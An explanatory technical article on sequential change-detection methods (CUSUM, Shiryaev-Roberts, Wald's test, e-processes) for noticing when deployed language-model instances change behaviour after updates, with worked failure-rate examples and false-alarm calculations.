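# Detecting which deployed model instance has changed behaviour after an update

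## Model instances, updates and the basic terms of change detection

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how soon an observer can notice a change in the process behind data that arrive one observation at a time. It began in factory quality control in the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs compared measurements from production lines with fixed limits. It was later used in seismic stations and power grids, among other places. Operators of AI models now have the same problem. A company may run hundreds of copies of a language model at once, on different machines and with different instructions, and alter some of them every week. If some copies then behave differently, the operator wants to detect this quickly, with few false alarms, and identify which copies changed.

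### One name, many instances

A model instance is one running configuration of a model. It includes the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and the system prompt, which contains the instructions that the operator places before every conversation. It also includes the tools the model can call and the software and hardware that run it. An endpoint is the address to which a customer's program sends requests. Several instances may handle requests sent to one endpoint.

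The same model name can refer to instances that are deployed differently. Anthropic offers Claude through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs it on three families of chips, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Each family needs its own optimizations, though the company aims for equal quality on all of them. On the two cloud platforms, customers can choose a regional endpoint, which keeps data within a given region, or a global one with dynamic routing, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*.

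Sometimes a different model from the one requested answers. An Anthropic help page says automated safety checks run on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. When a check blocks a request, an Opus model may respond instead, and the user is meant to see the switch. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported the company's early figure that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran on Fable throughout.

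Differences between companies serving the same model can be larger. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent a fixed set of prompts to several providers of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct and compared the answers over time. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra detected a change, while checks of Moonshot's own endpoint detected none.

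### What an update can alter

An update is any deliberate alteration to an instance. Recent examples range from the weights to the routing of requests:

- Weights: on November 24, 2026 OpenAI pointed the name chat-latest at a new snapshot, meaning a new frozen version of a model, as OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records.
- System prompt: on April 16, 2026 Anthropic added a length limit to the instructions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and withdrew it four days later because coding quality had dropped, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.
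- Default settings: on March 4, 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium.
- Serving software: new Anthropic code for selecting tokens, the fragments from which a model builds text, exposed a dormant compiler bug.
- Hardware: in December 2025 the provider Parasail moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, and confirmed the move when Leshin and colleagues had flagged a change.
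- Routing: a load-balancing change at Anthropic sent more short requests to servers configured for very long ones.

Testing before release does not catch every regression. Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks and found none, but after users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations that showed a 3% drop.

Version names are only partly useful to customers trying to detect a change. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change, but it may still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It says the most likely cause of unexpected behaviour under a stable ID is an infrastructure update. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* warns that the snapshot behind the name chat-latest "will be regularly updated" and recommends another model for production use. A model with a more specific name can also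 change without being renamed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe such a change to the style of GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28.

Providers announced those updates, but many others come without an announcement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. Some changes also happen without the provider's approval. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

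### From responses to a stream of scores

To monitor an instance, an operator first has to turn text into numbers. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats each completed interaction as a record of the prompt and its context, the response, and any later feedback from a user or tool. A score is a number computed from that record, sometimes together with earlier records. It might measure factual accuracy, refusals, or agreement with a human's correction. An instance's scores, in time order, form its stream.

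In the running example, each response scores 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not. The instance normally fails on 5% of responses. At some unknown moment an update raises this to 15%. The operator will tolerate one false alarm per million scored responses.

The baseline is the distribution of scores before any change, which in the example is a single number, 5%. It depends on the test conditions as well as the instance. Anthropic's *Infrastructure noise* describes running one Claude model through the same tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents, under six allowances of computing resources. The success rate rose with the allowance. Under the strictest setting, a momentary spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Moving such a test to smaller machines could therefore produce more failures from an unchanged instance.

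### Change point, alarm and delay

The scores in the stream are X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. The change point, ν (the Greek letter nu), is the unknown time from which the scores no longer follow their baseline distribution. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) calls the baseline distribution f₀ and the distribution from ν onwards f₁. If the distribution never changes, ν is infinite.

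A monitoring rule raises an alarm at some time T. The decision to raise an alarm after n scores can depend only on those n scores, because later ones do not yet exist. A time T that meets this condition is called a stopping time. An alarm is false if it comes before the change at time ν, that is, if T < ν.

Two averages describe how good a rule is. The average run length is the expected number of scores until a false alarm when nothing has changed:

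ARL(T) = E∞[T],

where E∞ denotes an average over streams without a change. The example requires an average run length of at least 1,000,000. What that means on the calendar depends on traffic. An instance with 200 scored responses a day needs almost fourteen years to produce a million scores, while one with 200 a second needs 83 minutes.

The detection delay is the number of scores between the change point and the alarm, T − ν. If the failure rate rises at score 5,001 and the alarm comes at score 5,241, the delay is 240. Its average, taken over streams in which the alarm does not come too early, is

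E_ν[T − ν | T ≥ ν].

The average detection delay can vary with the position of the change point, so theorists usually judge a rule by its worst case. An operator who demands more evidence before an alarm gets a longer run length but also a longer delay.

### The evidence in a single score

The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly a score x favours the changed distribution over the baseline:

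ℓ(x) = ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)].

In the running example it takes only two values.

| Score | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (failure) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 | ln 3 = +1.099 |
| 0 (success) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.895 | −0.111 |

A failure is three times as probable after the change as before it, while a success is only slightly less probable. So a failure counts heavily towards a change, and it takes about ten successes to cancel one failure. If the scores are independent, their probability ratios multiply, and the logarithms of the ratios add. An operator can therefore keep a running total of evidence with one addition per response.

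After the change this total rises on average by

0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111 = +0.070

per score. Before the change the same calculation, with 5% failures and 95% successes, gives −0.051. The total thus drifts downward while the instance is healthy and turns upward once the failure rate has risen.

The figure of 0.070 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the changed distribution from the baseline: the average log-likelihood ratio per score after the change. For scores with separate values it is

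I = Σ f₁(x) ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)],

with the sum taken over all possible scores. It sets the speed at which detection is possible. As Halme and Koivunen explain, when the required average run length is large, the shortest delay that any rule can achieve is roughly the logarithm of that run length divided by I. Half the divergence means twice the delay.

Small changes are much harder to detect. A rise from 5% to 7% is one fifth as large as a rise from 5% to 15%, but its divergence is only 0.0038, about one nineteenth as large. Even for the larger rise, a single response is weak evidence. After the change, the log-likelihood ratio of one score has a standard deviation of 0.43, about six times its mean, so it takes about 38 scores for the mean of the summed ratios to equal their standard deviation.

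### Why a daily test falls short

A simpler plan, testing the instance every day and raising an alarm whenever the result is statistically significant, would produce too many false alarms. Suppose the operator scores 200 responses a day and an unchanged instance fails on ten of them on average. A conventional test at the 5% level would raise an alarm at 16 or more failures, which an unchanged instance reaches on 4.4% of days. That is about one false alarm every 4,500 responses, far above the tolerated rate of one per million. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 74%.

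Pooling all the data collected so far and retesting it each day slows the growth of this error but does not stop it. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives figures that Armitage and colleagues worked out in 1969. With a 5% test, the chance of a false positive reaches 14.2% after five looks at the data, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Statisticians who run clinical trials handle this by using a stricter threshold at each look. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts that, for one scenario with ten looks, McPherson found that a threshold of 1.07% reduced the overall error from nearly 20% to 5%. But this correction relies on a planned number of looks, and the monitoring of a deployed model has no planned end. Pooling also hides a late change among months of good data.

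The operator could instead keep the daily batches separate and raise the alarm threshold to 23 failures. An unchanged instance reaches that threshold about once in 5,250 days, which meets the tolerance of one false alarm per million responses. If the failure rate jumped to 15%, the alarm would still go off on the first full day more than 90% of the time.

If the failure rate rose to 7%, the daily count would reach 23 on only 1.3% of days, so the alarm would take about 75 days, or 15,000 responses. Yet after twenty days the instance would have produced about 280 failures where the baseline predicts 200, an excess of nearly six standard deviations. The test misses this excess because it uses each day's count separately. Halme and Koivunen make the same criticism of Shewhart's original rule, which uses only the latest data point and can be very slow to detect small changes. CUSUM, which E. S.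 Page published in 1954, instead accumulates evidence from one score to the next.

### What makes deployed models hard to watch

The calculation so far assumed that the operator knows both failure rates, that scores are independent, and that each stream comes from one known instance. None of these assumptions holds for deployed models, which are also very numerous.

An operator seldom knows in advance what an update will do. The log-likelihood ratios in the table are calculated for a rise in the failure rate to 15%, and the running total drifts upward only if the true rate exceeds 9.2%. If an update raised the rate from 5% to 8%, the total would keep drifting downward, much as it does for a healthy instance. An update may also change refusals or the format of the output without changing the failure rate, and counting failures would not detect this.

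Response scores are not independent, because earlier parts of a conversation affect later ones. Users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into the next prompt, and retrieved documents shape several responses in a row. Xie therefore describes a deployed language model as a dependent process, where the natural change to look for is in the distribution of each score given the past. In practice, failures may come in clusters, and a detection rule built for independent scores may raise a false alarm on an ordinary cluster. A thousand responses from fifty long conversations can also hold much less information than a thousand from separate users.

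Visibility is also poor, especially for customers, who see an endpoint but not the instances behind it. Suppose every instance fails on 5% of responses and requests are spread evenly. If one instance in twenty starts failing on 15%, the endpoint's failure rate rises only to 5.5%. Leshin and colleagues add that providers may constantly route requests across dissimilar machines, which makes it harder to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that was always somewhat unstable.

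Detection becomes harder as the number of instances grows. With 100 independent streams, each under a rule with an average run length of a million, an operator should expect a false alarm somewhere in the fleet about every 10,000 scores per stream. At 200 responses a day per stream, that is every 50 days, compared with almost fourteen years for a single stream. A true alarm may still point to the wrong instance, an error known as false identification. Scoring responses also costs money, so the operator may be able to check only a few of the hundred instances at each step and may miss the one that changed.

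## The CUSUM, Shiryaev and Shiryaev-Roberts rules and the sense in which each is optimal

The theory is most complete for the simplest case: one instance, independent scores, and failure rates known both before and after the change. Most later methods build on three rules for this case: CUSUM, Shiryaev's rule and the Shiryaev-Roberts rule. All three start from the probability ratio of each score,

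Λₙ = f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ),

which in the running example is 3 for a failure and 0.895 for a success. They differ in how they combine these ratios when nobody knows where the change point lies.

### CUSUM

If a change could only have begun at score k, the evidence for it after n scores would be the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from k to n. CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum:

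Wₙ = max over k ≤ n of [ℓ(X_k) + … + ℓ(Xₙ)],

or zero if all these sums are negative. It raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. The operator need not store old scores, because the same number follows from a one-line update:

Wₙ = max{0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)}, with W₀ = 0.

A total below zero means the scores so far favour the baseline. Dropping them can only strengthen the evidence for a change that starts later, so the rule resets the total to zero. This keeps months of good data from hiding a late change, as they would if an operator pooled all the data.

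The table follows twelve scores from the running example. Its last column shows the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, explained below, for the same scores.

| n | Score | Added to the total | CUSUM Wₙ | Shiryaev-Roberts Rₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.111 (reset) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.111 (reset) | 0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 | +1.099 | 1.10 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.111 | 0.99 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.111 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
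| 6 | 0 | −0.111 | 0.76 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.111 | 0.65 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 1 | +1.099 | 1.75 | 27.7 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.111 | 1.64 | 25.7 |
| 10 | 1 | +1.099 | 2.74 | 80.0 |
| 11 | 1 | +1.099 | 3.84 | 243.1 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.111 | 3.73 | 218.4 |

Four failures in the last ten scores have raised the total to 3.73. An unchanged instance's total gets that high about once every thousand scores, so this is no reason for an alarm yet. The total last reset at score 2, so if the instance changed, the change most likely began at score 3. An operator can compare the timing of that score with the log of recent updates.

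CUSUM is closely related to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, an older test that chooses between two hypotheses by adding up log-likelihood ratios until the total leaves a fixed interval. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that, for independent observations, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. CUSUM in effect runs Wald's test between 0 and b and starts a new one each time the total falls to 0.

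### Shiryaev's rule and the Shiryaev-Roberts rule

In the early 1960s Albert Shiryaev treated the change point as random, with a known distribution. He assumed that a change that has not yet happened begins at the next score with a fixed probability ρ, so that

P(ν = k) = ρ(1 − ρ)^(k−1).

Bayes' theorem then gives pₙ, the probability that the change has already happened, given the first n scores. The update has two steps. Before looking at score n, the operator allows for a change that begins with it:

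qₙ = pₙ₋₁ + (1 − pₙ₋₁)ρ.

The operator then weighs in the new score:

pₙ = qₙΛₙ / (qₙΛₙ + 1 − qₙ).

Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm when pₙ reaches 1 − α. At that moment the probability that nothing has changed is at most α, so the overall probability of a false alarm is also at most α.

Suppose harmful changes occur on average once per 10,000 scored responses, so ρ = 0.0001. After the twelve scores in the table, the probability of a change is only 2.1%, because changes are rare even though the recent failures suggest one.

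An operator may have no idea how often changes occur. The Shiryaev-Roberts rule gives every possible change point the same weight and adds up their likelihood ratios:

Rₙ = Σ (k = 1 to n) Λ_k × Λ_(k+1) × … × Λₙ.

It raises an alarm when Rₙ reaches a threshold A. This statistic also has a short update:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)Λₙ, with R₀ = 0.

The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the change begins with the current score. Shiryaev studied the rule for a change in the drift of a continuous random process, and S. W. Roberts arrived at it independently in 1966 for a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. According to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011), Moshe Pollak named the rule after both men in 1985.

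When ρ is small, the odds of a change, pₙ/(1 − pₙ), are approximately ρRₙ. In the example, 0.0001 × 218 gives odds of 0.022, which matches the 2.1% probability. Dividing the odds in Shiryaev's rule by ρ and letting ρ go to zero gives Rₙ, the statistic used in the Shiryaev-Roberts rule.

In the table, the CUSUM total falls with each success between scores 4 and 7. Rₙ rises slowly over the same scores because it is a sum rather than a maximum, and each score adds a term for another possible change point. A long run of successes takes the CUSUM total to 0 and Rₙ to 8.5.

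### Setting the threshold

The false-alarm guarantee for the Shiryaev-Roberts rule follows from a simple property of probability ratios. When nothing has changed, their average is exactly 1:

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1.

The update therefore raises Rₙ by 1 per score on average, whatever its current value. Subtracting n leaves a quantity with no tendency to rise or fall, which mathematicians call a martingale. Doob's optional stopping theorem, which Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, state with its conditions, extends this property to the random time of the alarm:

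E∞[R_T − T] = 0, so E∞[T] = E∞[R_T] ≥ A.

The last step holds because R_T has reached A when the alarm sounds. The average run length is therefore at least the threshold A, so a threshold of 1,000,000 meets the requirement of the running example.

A bound for CUSUM follows. When Wₙ is positive, e^(Wₙ) is the largest of the likelihood ratios that Rₙ adds up, and the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. CUSUM with threshold b therefore never raises an alarm before Rₙ has reached e^b, and its average run length is at least e^b. The example needs

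b = ln(1,000,000) = 13.8.

Starting from zero, thirteen failures in a row would be enough to reach it.

The two thresholds lie on different scales. Halme and Koivunen write that the bound e^b also applies to the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, but they compare b with Rₙ itself. The bound is correct only if the operator compares b with the logarithm of Rₙ. With a threshold of 13.8 on Rₙ, an unchanged instance in the running example would cause a false alarm about every 25 scores.

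Both guarantees are on the safe side, but by very different margins. Rₙ usually jumps past its threshold instead of landing on it. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky give the approximation A/ζ for the average run length, where ζ is a constant between 0 and 1 that corrects for the jump. In the example ζ is about 0.68. CUSUM has far more slack, because neighbouring starting points have similar likelihood ratios and their sum is much larger than the largest of them. The same kind of correction gives these figures:

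| Rule | Scale of the threshold | Threshold from the bound | Average run length it gives | Threshold for one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | logarithm | 13.8 | about 30 million | about 10.4 |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | ratio | 1,000,000 | about 1.5 million | about 680,000 |

An operator who uses CUSUM with the textbook threshold thus gets about thirty times the required protection against false alarms, but detects changes later than necessary. Simulating an unchanged stream is a simple way to find a lower threshold that still meets the requirement.

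Pollak and Tartakovsky showed in 2009 that, for independent scores, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution. So even when the average run length is one million scores, the probability of a false alarm is about 10% in the first 100,000 scores and 63% in the first million.

### The delay, and why no rule can do much better

After the change, the log-likelihood ratios rise by I = 0.070 per score on average. Wald's identity states that the expected total at the alarm equals this average multiplied by the expected number of scores. Since the total must reach b,

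expected delay ≈ b / I = 13.8 / 0.070 ≈ 197 responses.

This approximation ignores two small effects. The total overshoots the threshold, which lengthens the delay by a few responses, and the resets discard some early evidence against a change, which shortens it by more. Allowing for both gives a delay of about 190 responses. The threshold of 10.4 reduces the delay to about 140 responses, but it also reduces the average run length from thirty million to one million.

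The gain over the daily test is largest for small changes. The daily test takes about 75 days to detect a rise from 5% to 7%, while a CUSUM whose log-likelihood ratios assume 7% takes at most about 18 days, or 3,700 responses.

Lorden in 1971, and later Tze Leung Lai under a weaker definition of delay, proved the lower limit on delay mentioned earlier, which is about ln γ / I for a large average run length γ. The argument compares the same scores with and without a change. If a rule averages a million scores between false alarms, then at some point in the stream its probability of a false alarm in the next m scores must be at most m in a million. Otherwise the alarms would come too often. Now let the change begin at that point. It makes each possible run of m scores more or less probable by a factor equal to its likelihood ratio, which is typically about e^(mI). The probability of an alarm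 within m scores of the change is therefore at most about

(m / γ) × e^(mI).

For m = 50, the typical likelihood ratio is 33, and the probability of an alarm is below 0.2%. A rule can detect the change reliably only when mI is close to ln γ.

The bound describes what happens as γ grows without limit, so it is only a guide at one million. That is why a well-tuned CUSUM can take 140 responses when ln γ / I is 197. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky give a sharper approximation for the smallest worst-case delay,

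(1/I) × [ln(γζ) + ϰ − C],

where ϰ is the average overshoot and C reflects chance evidence on either side of the true change point. When I is small, dividing C by it takes dozens of responses off the simple estimate.

The delay grows only logarithmically as the tolerated false-alarm rate falls, so reducing that rate from one per million responses to one per ten million adds ln 10 / 0.070, or about 33 responses, to the delay.

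### Three ways to judge a delay

No rule has the shortest average delay for every change point. A rule that did best for a change at score 1 would do worse than some other rule for a change at score 5,000. Calling a rule optimal therefore requires choosing how to summarise the delays for different change points in one number.

Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, proposed the most cautious choice in 1971. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, much of his early work on change detection grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden's criterion takes the worst change point and also the worst possible scores before it:

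sup over ν, ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_(ν−1)].

Here "sup" means the largest value, "ess sup" means the largest over all pasts with positive probability, and the plus sign counts a negative delay as zero. For CUSUM, the worst past is one that leaves the total at zero when the change arrives. A new CUSUM also starts at zero, so its worst-case delay is the same for every change point, and an operator can calculate it by assuming that the change comes at the start. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) uses this shortcut.

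Pollak's criterion, from 1985, keeps the worst change point but averages over the scores before it, among streams with no alarm so far:

sup over ν of E_ν[T − ν | T ≥ ν].

It can never exceed Lorden's value. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky prefer it because they consider Lorden's double worst case too pessimistic.

The choice of criterion for a deployed model depends partly on what determines the timing of the change. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives both criteria from one general description of the change time. Pollak's criterion allows the change time to have any distribution but assumes that it does not depend on the scores, while Lorden's also allows it to depend on them. A compiler bug that appears at a time unrelated to the scores fits Pollak's assumption. But if a team releases updates only when the failure monitor is quiet, changes will tend to arrive when the CUSUM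 total is low, and Lorden's more pessimistic criterion is then a better fit.

Shiryaev's criterion also averages over change points, using the assumed distribution of ν. It minimizes the average delay E[(T − ν)⁺] while keeping the probability of a false alarm, P(T < ν), at or below α. This limit differs from a limit on the average run length. With α = 1% and ρ = 0.0001, at most one alarm in a hundred would come before the change, and the rule would raise an alarm when Rₙ reached about 990,000. That is almost the same threshold as for an average run length of a million. If changes were ten times as frequent, the threshold would be about 99,000.

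### What mathematicians have proved

Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under his criterion, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible worst-case delay tends to 1 as the average run length grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under the same criterion. For every γ, it has the smallest worst-case delay among all rules with an average run length of at least γ, provided that its threshold makes its own average run length equal to γ. In the running example, the threshold of 10.4 approximately meets this condition, but the textbook threshold of 13.8 does not. Under Pollak's criterion, CUSUM is asymptotically but not exactly optimal.

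Shiryaev proved in 1963 that his rule is exactly optimal under his own criterion when the change point follows the geometric distribution given above. The proof requires a threshold that makes the false-alarm probability exactly α, which Polunchenko and Tartakovsky note is rarely possible. The guarantee also depends on the assumed frequency of changes, ρ, which an operator who has seen three harmful updates in a year can estimate only roughly.

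The best-known exact result for the Shiryaev-Roberts rule concerns changes that come late. In *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007) considered an operator who restarts the rule after each false alarm and waits a very long time for a real change. They proved that no other rule with the same average run length detects this change faster on average. The proof starts from Shiryaev's rule and lets ρ go to zero. The result is more relevant to a very busy instance, where many false alarms may come before a real change. On an instance that takes years to produce a million scores, the first alarm is more likely to be real.

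Pollak's criterion is the hardest to satisfy exactly. The plain Shiryaev-Roberts rule's delay exceeds the best possible by at most a bounded number of scores, however large the average run length. The rule is slowest to detect a change at the start, because R₀ = 0 is further from the threshold than the values Rₙ usually takes later. Pollak therefore started the statistic at a random value, drawn from the distribution Rₙ settles into when nothing has changed and no alarm has sounded. The average delay is then the same for every change point, and its distance from the optimum shrinks to zero as the average run length grows.

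For more than two decades, no one knew whether this randomized rule was exactly optimal. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2010), in *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution*, showed that it is not. In their counterexample, the scores follow an exponential distribution whose mean halves at the change, and a carefully chosen fixed starting value gives a smaller worst-case delay than the random one. The proof covers only average run lengths below about 2.2, which are too short for practical use. In other examples, Moustakides and colleagues found numerically that the fixed start reduced the worst-case delay only slightly.

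Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved the exact problem for every finite average run length. Instead of minimizing the worst delay directly, Tajer fixes a limit r on the delay and finds the largest average run length that any rule can achieve within it. This turns the problem into a linear one, although with infinitely many variables. The smallest r that allows the required run length is the optimal delay. Cutting the problem off after finitely many scores gives rules that come as close to the optimum as desired. Their statistic follows the update

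Mₙ = ωₙ + ΛₙMₙ₋₁,

with a threshold that can also vary with n. If the added weight ωₙ and the threshold are constant, this is the Shiryaev-Roberts rule on a different scale. Tajer did not assume this form in advance; it came out of the optimization over all possible rules.

For the running example, Tajer's explicit formula applies only up to an average run length of 20. At exactly 20, the optimal rule is to raise an alarm at the first failure. This takes 20 responses on average for an unchanged instance and 6.7 for a changed one, and no rule can improve on that pair. For an average run length of a million, an operator would need the numerical method, which can take considerable computation. In an example with normally distributed scores and an average run length of only 5, Tajer's error bound requires a cut-off at 1,376 scores to guarantee an answer within 0.01 of the optimum. Simpler rules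 already come close to the optimum when γ is large, so the result matters more for theory than for choosing a monitor.

### How the rules compare on one stream

Halme and Koivunen used simulations to compare CUSUM, Shiryaev-Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's rule, which assumed change probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/50 per score. The scores followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean rose from 0 to 0.5 at the change point. To make the comparison fair, they used 5,000 simulations to set each rule's threshold so that its average run length was 1,000.

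All four rules were slowest when the change came at the first score, because every statistic then started far from its threshold. CUSUM had the smallest delay in this worst case, as expected from Moustakides' theorem. For later changes the other three rules were faster than CUSUM, with little difference between Shiryaev-Roberts and Shiryaev's rule. An operator who restarts the monitor after every update and is worried about immediate damage therefore has a reason to choose CUSUM, while Shiryaev-Roberts suits a monitor that has been running for a long time.

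The simulations also agreed with the lower bound. The KL divergence for this shift is 0.5²/2 = 0.125, so the delay should grow by 8 scores for each unit of ln γ. The measured worst-case delays of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts both grew at that rate, so at large run lengths they differ by a roughly constant amount.

### What the optimality results assume

The theorems assume that the operator knows both distributions. In practice the distribution after the change is harder to know, so Pollak and Tartakovsky present this simple setting as a benchmark for the best achievable performance. When the new failure rate is unknown, a generalized likelihood ratio can estimate it from the scores, with some added delay in detection.

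Errors in the baseline matter too. If the healthy failure rate is really 6% instead of 5%, a CUSUM with the exact threshold of 10.4 would have an average run length of about 90,000 instead of a million. The cautious threshold of 13.8 would still give about a million. The slack in the textbook bound can therefore offset a small error in the baseline, though it looks wasteful when the baseline is certain.

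The scores must also be independent before and after the change. The martingale argument requires the average ratio to be 1 given everything seen so far, which does not hold if one failure makes the next more likely. If scores are dependent, the average run length may also summarise the false-alarm risk poorly, because the time to a false alarm need not be exponentially distributed.

The results concern one stream in which the operator sees every score. They do not cover how to divide a false-alarm allowance among several streams or how to choose which one to check next. Even for a single instance, the delay counts only scored responses. If the operator scores one response in ten, chosen at random, a delay of 140 scores means that users receive about 1,400 responses from the changed instance before the alarm.

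## Testing after a known update and watching for a change at an unknown time

CUSUM and the Shiryaev-Roberts rule are designed to detect a change at an unknown time, but the operator often knows when a change could have occurred. If an engineer installs a new system prompt on an instance at noon, noon is the only candidate change point, so the operator only needs a sequential test of whether the failure rate since then differs from the baseline.

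An operator needs a detection rule when the time of a change is unknown, either because the provider updates a model silently, because an update reaches instances in stages, or because its effect appears only later. The rule adds up the same log-likelihood ratios as a test run after a known update. The test can keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. A detection rule that reacts equally fast to a change at any date can make false alarms rare, but it can't give that guarantee.

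### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald published his test in 1945. In the running example it compares two hypotheses: the failure rate since the update is still 5%, or it is now 15%. The operator adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the scores since the update,

Sₙ = ℓ(X₁) + … + ℓ(Xₙ),

and concludes that the instance has changed if the sum reaches an upper boundary, or that it has not if the sum reaches a lower one. Unlike CUSUM's total, the sum can fall below zero.

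Two error probabilities determine the boundaries: α, the probability of declaring a change in an unchanged instance, and β, the probability of missing a real one. Any stream that ends at an upper boundary a is at least e^a times as probable with the change as without it. Therefore 1 − β ≥ e^a × α, which gives

a ≤ ln[(1 − β)/α].

Wald used this limit as the upper boundary and, by the same argument, ln[β/(1 − α)] as the lower one. With both error rates at 1%, the boundaries are +4.6 and −4.6.

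The log-likelihood ratio averages +0.070 per response after a change and −0.051 without one, so the test needs about 64 responses on average to confirm a change and about 89 to conclude that an instance has not changed. A test with a fixed sample size would need roughly 180 responses for the same error rates.

### Looking after every response

An update may stay in service for months, and the operator may not want to stop watching after 89 good responses. The operator can drop the lower boundary and follow the likelihood ratio itself:

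Eₙ = Λ₁ × Λ₂ × … × Λₙ, with E₀ = 1.

Statisticians describe this as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money, which triples after each failure and shrinks by about a tenth after each success. If the instance still fails on 5% of responses, the bet is fair.

The bettor's money is an example of an e-process, a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if nothing has changed. Jean Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a measure can become large:

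P∞(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on first reaching 1/α. The expected amount at that moment is at most 1 and at least 1/α times the probability of ever reaching 1/α, so that probability is at most α. With α = 1%, the operator can check Eₙ after every response, for as long as the instance runs, and raise an alarm when it reaches 100.

Other e-processes would give the same protection, but *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proves that none has a faster-growing expected logarithm than the likelihood ratio when both distributions are known. The protection depends on an accurate baseline. If the healthy failure rate is really 6%, the bet slightly favours the bettor, and the limit on the lifetime false-alarm probability rises from 1% to about 3.6%.

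### What each guarantee costs

Eₙ reaches 100 when the sum of log-likelihood ratios reaches ln 100 = 4.6. If the update raised the failure rate to 15%, this takes about

ln(100) / 0.070 ≈ 66 responses,

plus about six because the sum overshoots the threshold.

Suppose the operator updates 200 instances at once and wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm. Dividing this equally gives each instance a 0.005% chance and a threshold of 20,000. Detection then takes about 141 responses on each changed instance. The 1% limit holds even if the streams depend on one another, because the probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

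CUSUM with its textbook threshold takes about 197 responses to detect a change, but the change can begin at any time. The e-process assumes that the change begins with the update. If the instance first gives 1,000 healthy responses, the logarithm of Eₙ falls to about −51, and the test then needs about 790 responses to detect the change. CUSUM avoids this slowdown by resetting at zero, but it is certain to raise a false alarm if the instance runs long enough.

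*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes three limits on false alarms: a minimum average run length, a maximum probability within a chosen period, and a maximum probability over the whole stream. The last is the strictest and implies the other two.

For an instance that the operator will soon replace, it may be enough to limit the probability of a false alarm over a chosen period. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give a bound that covers the Shiryaev-Roberts rule. With threshold A, the probability of a false alarm in the first m scores is at most m/A. A threshold of one million keeps this probability at or below 1% for 10,000 responses, or fifty days at 200 a day. If the operator replaces every instance within fifty days, the ordinary rule guarantees this 1% limit for each instance's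 lifetime.

### Why a lifetime guarantee becomes slower with time

If the change could begin at any of m known points, the operator can start an e-process at each and give each a weight of 1/m. Their weighted sum is also an e-process, so raising an alarm when it reaches 100 still keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses a weighted sum of this kind to find failures that emerge partway through an audit. The alarm sounds no later than when the e-process that starts at the true change point reaches 100m, which takes about ln(100m)/0.070 responses. For 1,000 possible points, that is about 164 responses.

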